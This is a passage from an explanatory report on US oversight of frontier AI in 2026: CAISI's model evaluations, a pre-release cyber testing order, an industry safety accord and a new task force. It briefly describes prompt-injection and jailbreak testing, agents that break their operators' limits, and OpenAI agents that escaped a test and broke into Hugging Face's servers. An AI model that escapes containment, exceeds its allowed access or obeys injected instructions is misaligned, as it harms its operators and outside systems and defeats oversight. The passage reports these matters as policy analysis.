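CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found of similar ability and price. This time the Chinese model was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could compare, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. CAISI counted only the cost of tasks that both models solved. This keeps a model from looking cheap because it fails quickly, but it also leaves out the money spent on failures.

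### The assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI's newest published evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is dated July 8, and NIST released it on July 17. The Beijing company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026 as an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

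The table gives percentage scores on six of the nine capability benchmarks. CAISI had no V4 Pro result for ExploitBench and estimated the model's CTF-Archive-Diamond score from a subset of the tasks.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into working attacks | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
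| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| FrontierScience | Answer science olympiad questions | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Solve advanced high school mathematics problems | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |

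The five models now score within about two points of each other on the mathematics test, but they differ more on the cyber and programming tests. One cyber test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can within 300 messages. It earns credit for each of 16 steps, from crashing the program to running code of its own choice. Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned more than twice as much credit as GLM-5.2.

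GLM-5.2 did better on security than CAISI's findings on DeepSeek might suggest. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, which placed malicious instructions in emails, calendar events or documents, and none worked. CAISI then used an automated system that searches for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

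In CAISI's misuse tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose, even when CAISI used a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten attack-building tasks from ExploitBench that CAISI gave it without a malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models.

CAISI treats these misuse results as a lower bound. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can alter it to remove the refusals altogether, which prompt-based tests don't measure.

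### Weak points in the methods

The gap in months between Chinese and American models depends on which abilities are measured. In overall ability, GLM-5.2 matched an American model released six months earlier. In cyber ability alone, it matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The formula gives each model a single ability score, which works less well for models with uneven abilities. V4 Pro, for example, scored 96 percent on a mathematics test and an estimated 32 percent on hacking puzzles.

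The estimated gap also depends on how CAISI weights each domain. Its V4 Pro evaluation weighted five domains equally, and the published results for abstract reasoning came from one benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment has no abstract reasoning test, so the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six is not based on a like-for-like comparison.

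Private benchmarks give a better idea of how a model handles new work, because developers cannot train it on questions that nobody outside has seen. But outsiders also cannot check the questions or the grading, and CAISI belongs to a government department whose secretary wants American AI to win. CAISI reduced this concern in its V4 Pro evaluation by committing to its list of benchmarks in advance, which prevented it from dropping tests that DeepSeek did well on. It also reproduced some of the developers' own scores to check that it was running the models properly.

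Small choices in the test setup can change a score by several points. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics when CAISI did not use the prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI also ran the Chinese models on its own servers rather than through the developers' services, where extra filters might have changed the safety results. It tested the American models with their filters on. The safety comparison is therefore appropriate for a company deciding whether to host GLM-5.2 itself, but a poor guide for someone using Z.ai's website.

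Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that tests of AI agents have usually looked only at the end result, such as whether the agent booked the right flight. An agent can make a serious mistake and still reach the right result, and an evaluator who doesn't read the whole sequence of steps will miss the mistake. PortBench has this limit because it counts how many hidden checks the finished program passes. ExploitBench and the hijacking tests record more of what happens along the way. Kapoor also said there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

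### Money and directors

The center receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press. That is about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, which implies roughly $80 million for the UK institute. EA Crux Project also gives $10 million as the American institute's initial budget, so its funding does not seem to have grown with the number of models or the tasks in the Action Plan. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The company has an interest in a competent tester, particularly if the alternative is a security agency it knows less well. By May 2026, members of Congress had drafted bills to give the center a permanent basis in law, but none had passed.

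The center's leadership has been unstable. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, became director in April 2026 and held the post for four days. He had moved across the country and given up Anthropic stock to take the job. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in a dispute. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned within months. Since then, the head of NIST has also served as the center's acting director.

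### The halt in publication

White House officials also took control of what the center publishes. They told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while they finished Executive Order 14409. In June, after Trump signed the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* article, attributes both instructions to people familiar with the matter. CAISI continued testing internally.

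The same article describes a dispute inside the administration. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted model evaluation to give more weight to security. Other officials objected that the order had assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memorandum from the same week named security officials in its section on AI threats but did not mention CAISI.

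There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a browser could help attackers, and a company may share less if it expects the results to become public. The case is much weaker for the assessments that CAISI had been publishing, which covered models anyone could already download and gave scores rather than working attacks.

NIST still released the GLM-5.2 assessment about a month after the halt began, but the center has posted no newer model assessment on its website. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and on November 8 the Associated Press still described the center as having stopped publishing its research.

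On October 16, CAISSI, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains the guidance's main new term, "SI control incident," as a case in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. If an outsider tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies count the actions as instructed, so the case falls outside the definition. The ten practices include giving agents as little access as possible, routing their network traffic through a monitored gateway, and assuming that agents will often find any mistake in the setup.

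ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the agencies' guidance draws on CAISI's experience testing frontier models and recommends, among other steps, notifying the government of incidents. Companies can benefit from what the center has learned, but the guidance does not show the public how any particular model performed.

### Reporting to the White House

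On October 12, 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to CNA's summary of the report, they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center. A White House official said poor coordination with Commerce was the reason for bringing the center's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. The center also has a role in the government's 2026 framework for testing models before release.

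Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had confirmed the plan when the report appeared. In November the Associated Press (AP), citing two former government officials, described a looser arrangement in which CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center. The New Republic's *Trump Team Axes Cybersecurity Official at the Worst Time* reports that Cairncross is leaving his post and that the Defense Department's chief information officer will succeed him.

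Supporters of closer ties say they could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could soften or withhold findings that embarrass the technology industry. The center had little protection against that even inside Commerce, whose secretary used the DeepSeek evaluation to promote American products. When the center published its methods and scores, outsiders could compare them with politicians' claims, but they can no longer do that for new models. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the government should explain such consequential decisions in public, "and that's not happening."

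## Classified cyber tests and voluntary pre-release access

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, created a second way for the government to test unreleased models, alongside CAISI's existing agreements with developers. Under the order, security agencies lead the tests, which are limited to cyber capabilities, meaning a model's skill at finding software flaws and breaking into computers. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Agencies finished the framework for this access by August 1, but the White House did not publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who heard about the briefings.

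### Mythos Preview and the canceled signing

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find highly complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Its ability to work out exploits shortens the time a hacker needs to launch an attack. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), and the company withheld it from the public.

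Trump spent his first 15 months back in office removing constraints on AI developers. By early May, the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* traces officials' growing concern to Anthropic's warning that hackers could use Mythos to attack critical computer networks. The administration was on bad terms with Anthropic at the time. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had moved to drop the company from military work after a dispute over the safety limits it wanted in its contracts. The NSA still kept working with Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

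Trump planned to sign the order at a ceremony in May but called it off at the last minute, on May 21 according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters. Several technology executives had reportedly objected. According to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE, the draft called on developers to give the government access up to 90 days before release. Tech Jacks Solutions describes the review as mandatory, while SiliconANGLE's wording suggests a request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) says the order was delayed for weeks by infighting within the administration over how restrictive and mandatory the program should be.

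The signed order cut the period from 90 days to 30 and made it voluntary. The change matters to a company racing competitors. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by eight months, and 90 days is more than a third of that gap.

### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 of the order, printed as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns the work jointly to the treasury secretary, the defense secretary (acting through the NSA director), and the homeland security secretary (acting through the CISA director). They had 60 days, until August 1, and had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science and technology adviser, and the commerce secretary (through the NIST director). CAISI, as part of NIST, therefore had only an indirect, consultative role.

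Section 3(a) requires the three officials to build and maintain a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA director makes that determination but must first consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the CISA director and other Defense Department representatives, none of whom has a veto.

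The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate." A developer might therefore learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning which tasks it had passed or how close the decision was.

Designation marks a model as one the government would like to see early, but does not restrict it. It also affects who may get help using the model. Under Section 2(c), CISA must help federal agencies, states, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure obtain cyber tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order's examples of such operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which rarely have large security teams.

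**Section 3(b)** covers the voluntary framework. It allows a developer to do three things:

- Ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation.
- Give the government access to a covered frontier model, under agreed rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property and nondisclosure.
- Work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

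News reports, including Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) and one from WCCB Charlotte, often describe the access period as 30 days before public release. The order instead sets it at up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners." The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. Selected companies and institutions come next, then the general public. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, an analysis from the law firm Skadden, likewise expect a narrow release to partners after the government gets access.

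Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on March 31. The government's access could begin on March 1. The order sets no length for the stage between the banks' access and public release, so the public might get the model in April or in August. It is a mistake to read the order as meaning that everyone would have the model by March 31. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered the government one week would still comply with the order.

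Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes the government to require a license, a permit or "preclearance" before a company develops a new AI model or makes it available to others. An agency therefore cannot use Section 3 to make a developer wait for approval.

The protection in Section 3(c) applies only to Section 3, and Section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two models, and Section 3(c) did not prevent it. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could complain to officials but could not sue on the basis of the order.

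The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on computer crime, identity fraud and wire fraud.

### The clearinghouse

When a model finds thousands of flaws, people still have to confirm each one, write a fix and get users to install it. Section 2(d) directs the Treasury Department to form a clearinghouse for this work with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and infrastructure operators can choose whether to join.

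The clearinghouse coordinates scanning so that participants do not duplicate or disrupt each other's searches. It also looks for vulnerabilities itself and checks that reported ones are real. It then decides which flaws need fixing first and helps distribute the patches.

The agencies launched the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on July 14, after the July 2 deadline. The only written information they issued was a two-page press release, according to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026), a court statement by a lawyer at the nonprofit Protect Democracy. The public therefore does not know which companies belong or what they agreed to.

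Gold Eagle also depends on the 2015 information-sharing law, which expires on December 11, 2026. A senior White House official told reporters at the launch that without reauthorization "this effort is fundamentally challenged."

Funding for the clearinghouse is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service found that Treasury did not specifically request funds for it for fiscal year 2027. The Service also warned that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

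### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On June 5, Trump signed a companion to the order on model testing, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which is mainly about using models. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires defense and intelligence agencies to cooperate with AI companies so that national security staff get wide access to the best frontier models. The systems the agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must operate within the law.

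The memorandum also supports the order directly by assigning the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director to help industry protect data centers and advanced AI technology. Their help could include shared information, joint testing, research and technical support.

The two documents make the NSA both an examiner of frontier models and part of a community that wants to use them. This dual role gives developers a commercial reason to cooperate with a review they could legally refuse. It also gives the government an interest in getting capable models to its own staff quickly, which could conflict with a cautious review.

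### What is known of the August framework

On August 3 a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Semafor reported the next day that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports can be true if officials changed the draft after the comments or showed the companies only part of it.

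Officials went through the framework with companies in staff-level meetings at the White House on August 4. Forlini reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* adds that firms that weren't invited remained uninformed about the framework.

The fullest description of the contents is in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on several unnamed people briefed on the meetings:

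- A covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk."
- Open models are outside it, and nothing in it restricts them once their developers have released them.
- During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access.
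- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.
- Companies should submit models that are as close to release as possible.

This definition does not match the order. Section 3(a) mentions only cyber capabilities, while "national security risks" could cover much more. The order also does not distinguish between open and closed models. If the reports are accurate, an open model could cross the NSA's threshold and still be excluded from the framework built for models that cross it.

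Excluding open models makes some sense because the framework relies on staged release, and a developer cannot stage access to weights that anyone can download. But nobody can recall those weights once they are out, which is also a reason to examine an open model before release. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering adding open models later.

Observers disagree about whom the exclusion helps. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios, for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that many of the best open models are Chinese and that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought the policy could help Chinese companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some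 American developers of open models worry about the opposite effect at home, where customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

Adding open models would probably not bring in the Chinese developers. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework is a way to cooperate before release and "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. The government can restrict the use of such models in other ways, such as through procurement rules.

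Testing nearly finished models makes the results more relevant, because testers see something close to what customers will use. But it leaves less time to get problems fixed and misses the months in which a company experiments with the model internally. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Nolan reports that researchers at OpenAI traced the incident back to early May and to agents that were testing an unreleased model. A review shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent the incident.

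The reported limits on employees' access might reduce this risk during the review. Nolan takes them to mean that a company's staff could not freely use the model while the government evaluates it.

### Which models have gone through it

The clearest case is Astra, OpenAI's first model with cyber capability that the company calls "critical." OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman confirmed in early September that the administration had reviewed it, and he called the review a "productive process," according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He noted that the review was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." Neither he nor the government said whether the NSA had designated Astra a covered frontier model, how long officials had access, or what they found.

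Two reviews took place before the framework existed. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to the government in June and at first limited it to customers the administration had approved. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI described its participation as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026), and released the model on July 9. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber.

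GPT-5.6 went first to the government, then to approved customers, then to the public, the same order as in Section 3(b). Semafor had reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. If it does, the August document mostly records practices that agencies and companies had been improvising.

Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) claims that other new models are "moving through the secret review process now." But the group was suing to find out which companies were involved, so the claim is weak evidence about any particular model.

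### Attempts to obtain the text

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Reporters raised this with the White House official, who replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a Freedom of Information Act request. He argued that the agencies involved had no executive privilege and that final decisions of this kind were "textbook public records," Mitchell reports. On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four offices for the framework's text, legal basis and participants, and for similar records on Gold Eagle.

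The Office of the National Cyber Director said it would need more than 20 days to respond because of limited resources, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the group to paste its letter into the body of an email. BIS and the Treasury Department had not acknowledged the requests by September 1, when the group sued all four offices in federal court and asked for an injunction. None of them had produced a record by then, according to El-Mallawany. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

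### The objections and the administration's replies

The secrecy has drawn criticism from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies can read it. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime." The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders would not learn the criteria for a decision or the reasons behind it.

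People familiar with the August 4 meeting defended the secrecy to Mitchell on two grounds, national security and the fact that the document is still changing. National security is a good reason to hide the benchmark but a poor reason to hide the procedure. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to pass or fail them, and a foreign government could learn which attacks American officials fear most. Eligibility rules for trusted partners, however, would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, made the same distinction, saying there was "no good reason to hide how the program works." The fact that the document is still changing is an even weaker reason for secrecy, because agencies regularly publish draft rules and then amend them.

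The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published on October 9, 2026, focuses on the NSA director's double role of setting the standard and deciding which models meet it, which leaves no qualified outsider to catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, serve as independent assessors. These centers do not depend on AI developers for funding, and some already do cybersecurity work for the agencies involved. The government would still make final decisions, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. However, the extra assessment would have to fit into the same 30 days.

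Others object that participation is optional. The Congressional Research Service warns that even if every major developer takes part, the scheme could miss a dangerous model because the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. In the order, the administration answers by promising not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" and by relying on collaboration with industry.

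A leading American company has reasons to participate even though the order has no penalty for refusing. Levi and colleagues warn that a company that stays out could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity resources or becoming a trusted partner. Its executives would also remember what happened to Anthropic in June. These incentives are much weaker for a developer that sells nothing to the government and barely exist for a foreign one, so the voluntary approach works best on companies that were already cooperating.

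Because the order's definition is limited to cyber capabilities, it would also exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. CAISI can still test such a model under its own agreements, but the order does not give biosecurity specialists early access comparable to what it offers cyber defenders. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security. Section 1 presents the order as part of a cybersecurity effort, a narrower purpose that explains the limit to cyber capabilities.

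The order also provided no new money, so it is unclear what resources the benchmarking will have. Section 2(e) directed the White House budget office to look for existing grant programs with relevant funds. Those grants would go to applicants developing tools that detect vulnerabilities, so they would not pay for the NSA's tests or Treasury's staff.

### How it differs from the 2023 reporting duty

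Both orders were meant to give the government early knowledge of powerful models. They differ on all four of the points below.

| | Reporting duty under Order 14110 (2023) | Pre-release access under Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training, or ownership of a very large computing cluster | Cyber capabilities above a threshold set through a classified process |
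| Agency in charge | Commerce, through BIS | Treasury, NSA and CISA design the process; the NSA director designates models |
| Compulsion | Mandatory under the Defense Production Act, with fines or prison for willful violations | None |
| Risks covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and evasion of human control, among others | Cyber capabilities |

The 2023 trigger was public, and a company could work out before training whether it would apply. The 2026 trigger measures what a model can do, which is closer to what the government worries about. But it can't be applied until there is a model to test, and the developer has to ask the government what the threshold is.

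The two orders also differ in the access they give officials. The 2023 order required companies to report the results of their own safety tests but gave BIS no right to use the model. Officials who receive a model under the 2026 framework can run tests that the developer never thought of. In this respect, the framework is closer to the voluntary commitments the Biden White House secured in 2023, in which leading developers promised to test their systems before public release. Levi and colleagues see the new framework as a continuation of that approach. If a developer refuses, however, the 2026 order gives officials no right to know that the model exists.

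## Company audits and White House coordination

The government's pre-release tests are voluntary, and developers that decline them face no penalty. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which AI companies check their own safeguards and bring in outside auditors. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), and Trump made the term official government usage in an executive order the same day. On October 4, he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy.

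### What the companies promised

Trump posted the one-page accord on Truth Social after a White House lunch with technology executives. According to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026), Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI.

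Several guests did not sign the accord, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, AMD's Lisa Su and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories are not the same companies that have testing agreements with CAISI. Microsoft has an agreement but did not sign, while Meta signed but was not on CAISI's list in May.

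The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of checks:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."
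- **An internal checking team.** This team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
- **Board oversight.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

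The promise about hacking was a response to a series of incidents that summer. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed further incidents, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

If an AI agent gets past the limits on its network access during a test, the company's monitoring should detect this, and the internal team should find out why the limits failed and have them repaired. The auditor should later check that the repair and the monitoring both work. The board committee should read about all of it, but the government might never hear of the incident.

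### What the accord leaves out

When asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said, "I think it's morally binding." The accord has no penalties and creates no legal obligations (National Law Review, 2026). Its four commitments have no deadlines, and none requires a company to tell an agency about a failed audit or a dangerous result. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not set up a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

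The signatories agreed instead to meet regularly and develop standards themselves. This carries a legal risk because competitors that agree on how to develop a product can violate antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

On future regulation, the text commits nobody to anything. It only allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

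Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains that a company that breaks its promises could still face lawsuits from regulators or private parties over unfair or deceptive practices, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could act if a public company's breach amounted to a material misrepresentation to investors. Such a case would be much easier to bring against a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor than against one with weak controls. The accord calls for "robust" controls without defining the word, so almost any company could claim to have them.

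The accord could also affect companies that did not sign it, because it states that every company training and deploying frontier models should adopt the four layers. Customers might write them into contracts, and courts or insurers might treat them as reasonable care. This would take years and would depend on the companies writing standards specific enough for others to apply.

### A hired auditor and a government tester

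The accord's auditor assesses the company's controls, which requires logs, incident records and conversations with staff. A government tester who receives a model before release can measure what the model can do, in some cases with classified tasks that no private auditor could use. A tester at the NSA might discover that the model can break into a power company's network, which an auditor could miss even after finding every alarm in working order. But the tester might have no idea whether anyone at the developer reads the alarms.

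The accord sets no minimum level of access, so how much the auditor sees will depend on its agreement with the company. An auditor limited to written policies and a few interviews would learn much less than one with access to the training systems.

The accord calls the auditor "independent" but lets the company choose it. An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to soften its findings, although reporting to a committee of directors gives it some protection from the managers whose work it criticizes. California has started to address who is qualified to audit, with laws signed in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Government testers do not depend on a developer's fees, but they work for an administration that promotes American AI and wants to use it.

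Neither kind of check guarantees that the public will see the results. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord does not require the company to publish anything. The NSA's benchmark is classified, and CAISI's successor has stopped publishing model assessments. The accord therefore gives customers comparing the signatories' models no new information unless the companies volunteer it.

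### The arguments over self-policing

Zuckerberg made the most concrete case for the accord, calling it "a significant positive step" that every major American lab had committed to several layers of audits and reviews. He said this should give people more confidence in the technology, and described the accord as "a start" that the whole industry could accept (NDTV Profit, *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'*, 2026). Amodei said the companies and the president could "win safely" by working together, and Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the meeting, has also called for voluntary commitments, while other members of Congress have introduced mandatory safeguards.

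Under a voluntary promise, a company can appoint an auditor this month, whereas a statute could take years. The company's engineers also know more about its systems than any outside agency does. But most of the people who make these arguments run the companies that a stricter rule would bind.

Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster." In comments reported by MercoPress, Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the companies get to "define what counts as safety," and Professor Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne warned that this could mean "only minimal safeguards."

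Weatherall's objection is the hardest to answer, since the signatories will write the standards, choose the auditors and decide what to publish. An outside auditor could still catch a company breaking its own rules, but would have less to report if the rules were too weak. Zuckerberg's reply that the accord is only a start would be more persuasive if the text included a date for the next step.

There is little public evidence so far that the companies have kept their promises. On November 2, Arnold & Porter was still telling clients to watch for the standards that the companies would develop. Many developers had internal safety teams before September, so having one shows little about the accord's effect. MercoPress, citing the BBC, reports that OpenAI canceled a model's release over safety concerns the day before the signing, so that decision cannot be credited to the accord either. The clearest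 sign of a change would be a company naming its auditor and publishing at least a summary of the auditor's findings.

The voluntary commitments President Biden obtained from leading companies in July and September 2023 are a precedent. Crowell & Moring notes that models have become much more powerful since then and that recent breaches by AI agents have heightened concern.

### The Super Intelligence Force

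At the September meeting Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but on October 4 he announced a task force of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes him as a corporate lawyer who chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and took over the intelligence post in August 2026.

The White House had released few details about the task force by mid-October. Outsiders know about its membership and duties mostly from press accounts of its charter, particularly one in the *Wall Street Journal*. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* summarizes that account.

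| Role | People named |
|---|---|
| Chair | Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence |
| Vice chairs | Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, under secretary of defense for research and engineering; Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management |
| Members include | Vice President JD Vance; Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent; White House chief of staff Susie Wiles; her deputy Richard Walters |
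| Outside participants | David Sacks, venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser; Condoleezza Rice, former secretary of state |

That summary's incomplete list of names includes no one from the Commerce Department, which runs both the export controls and CAISSI. The administration was also reportedly planning to move senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Kupor has an industry background as a former managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.

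The task force reviews risks and makes recommendations. According to its reported charter, industry is the main manager of AI risk, and the group should look for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing law. Nothing in these accounts indicates that the task force can subpoena a company, inspect a model or delay a release. Its members keep the powers of their own agencies, so Ferguson's FTC could pursue a signatory for breaking a public promise.

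Trump gave the group 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report is due by February 1, 2027, if the period began with the announcement. During that time, the group is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group will examine risks to finance, energy, transportation, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply, as well as biosecurity. The report will also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. It will go to Trump and Wiles. The administration can extend the group's term or transfer its work to an agency.

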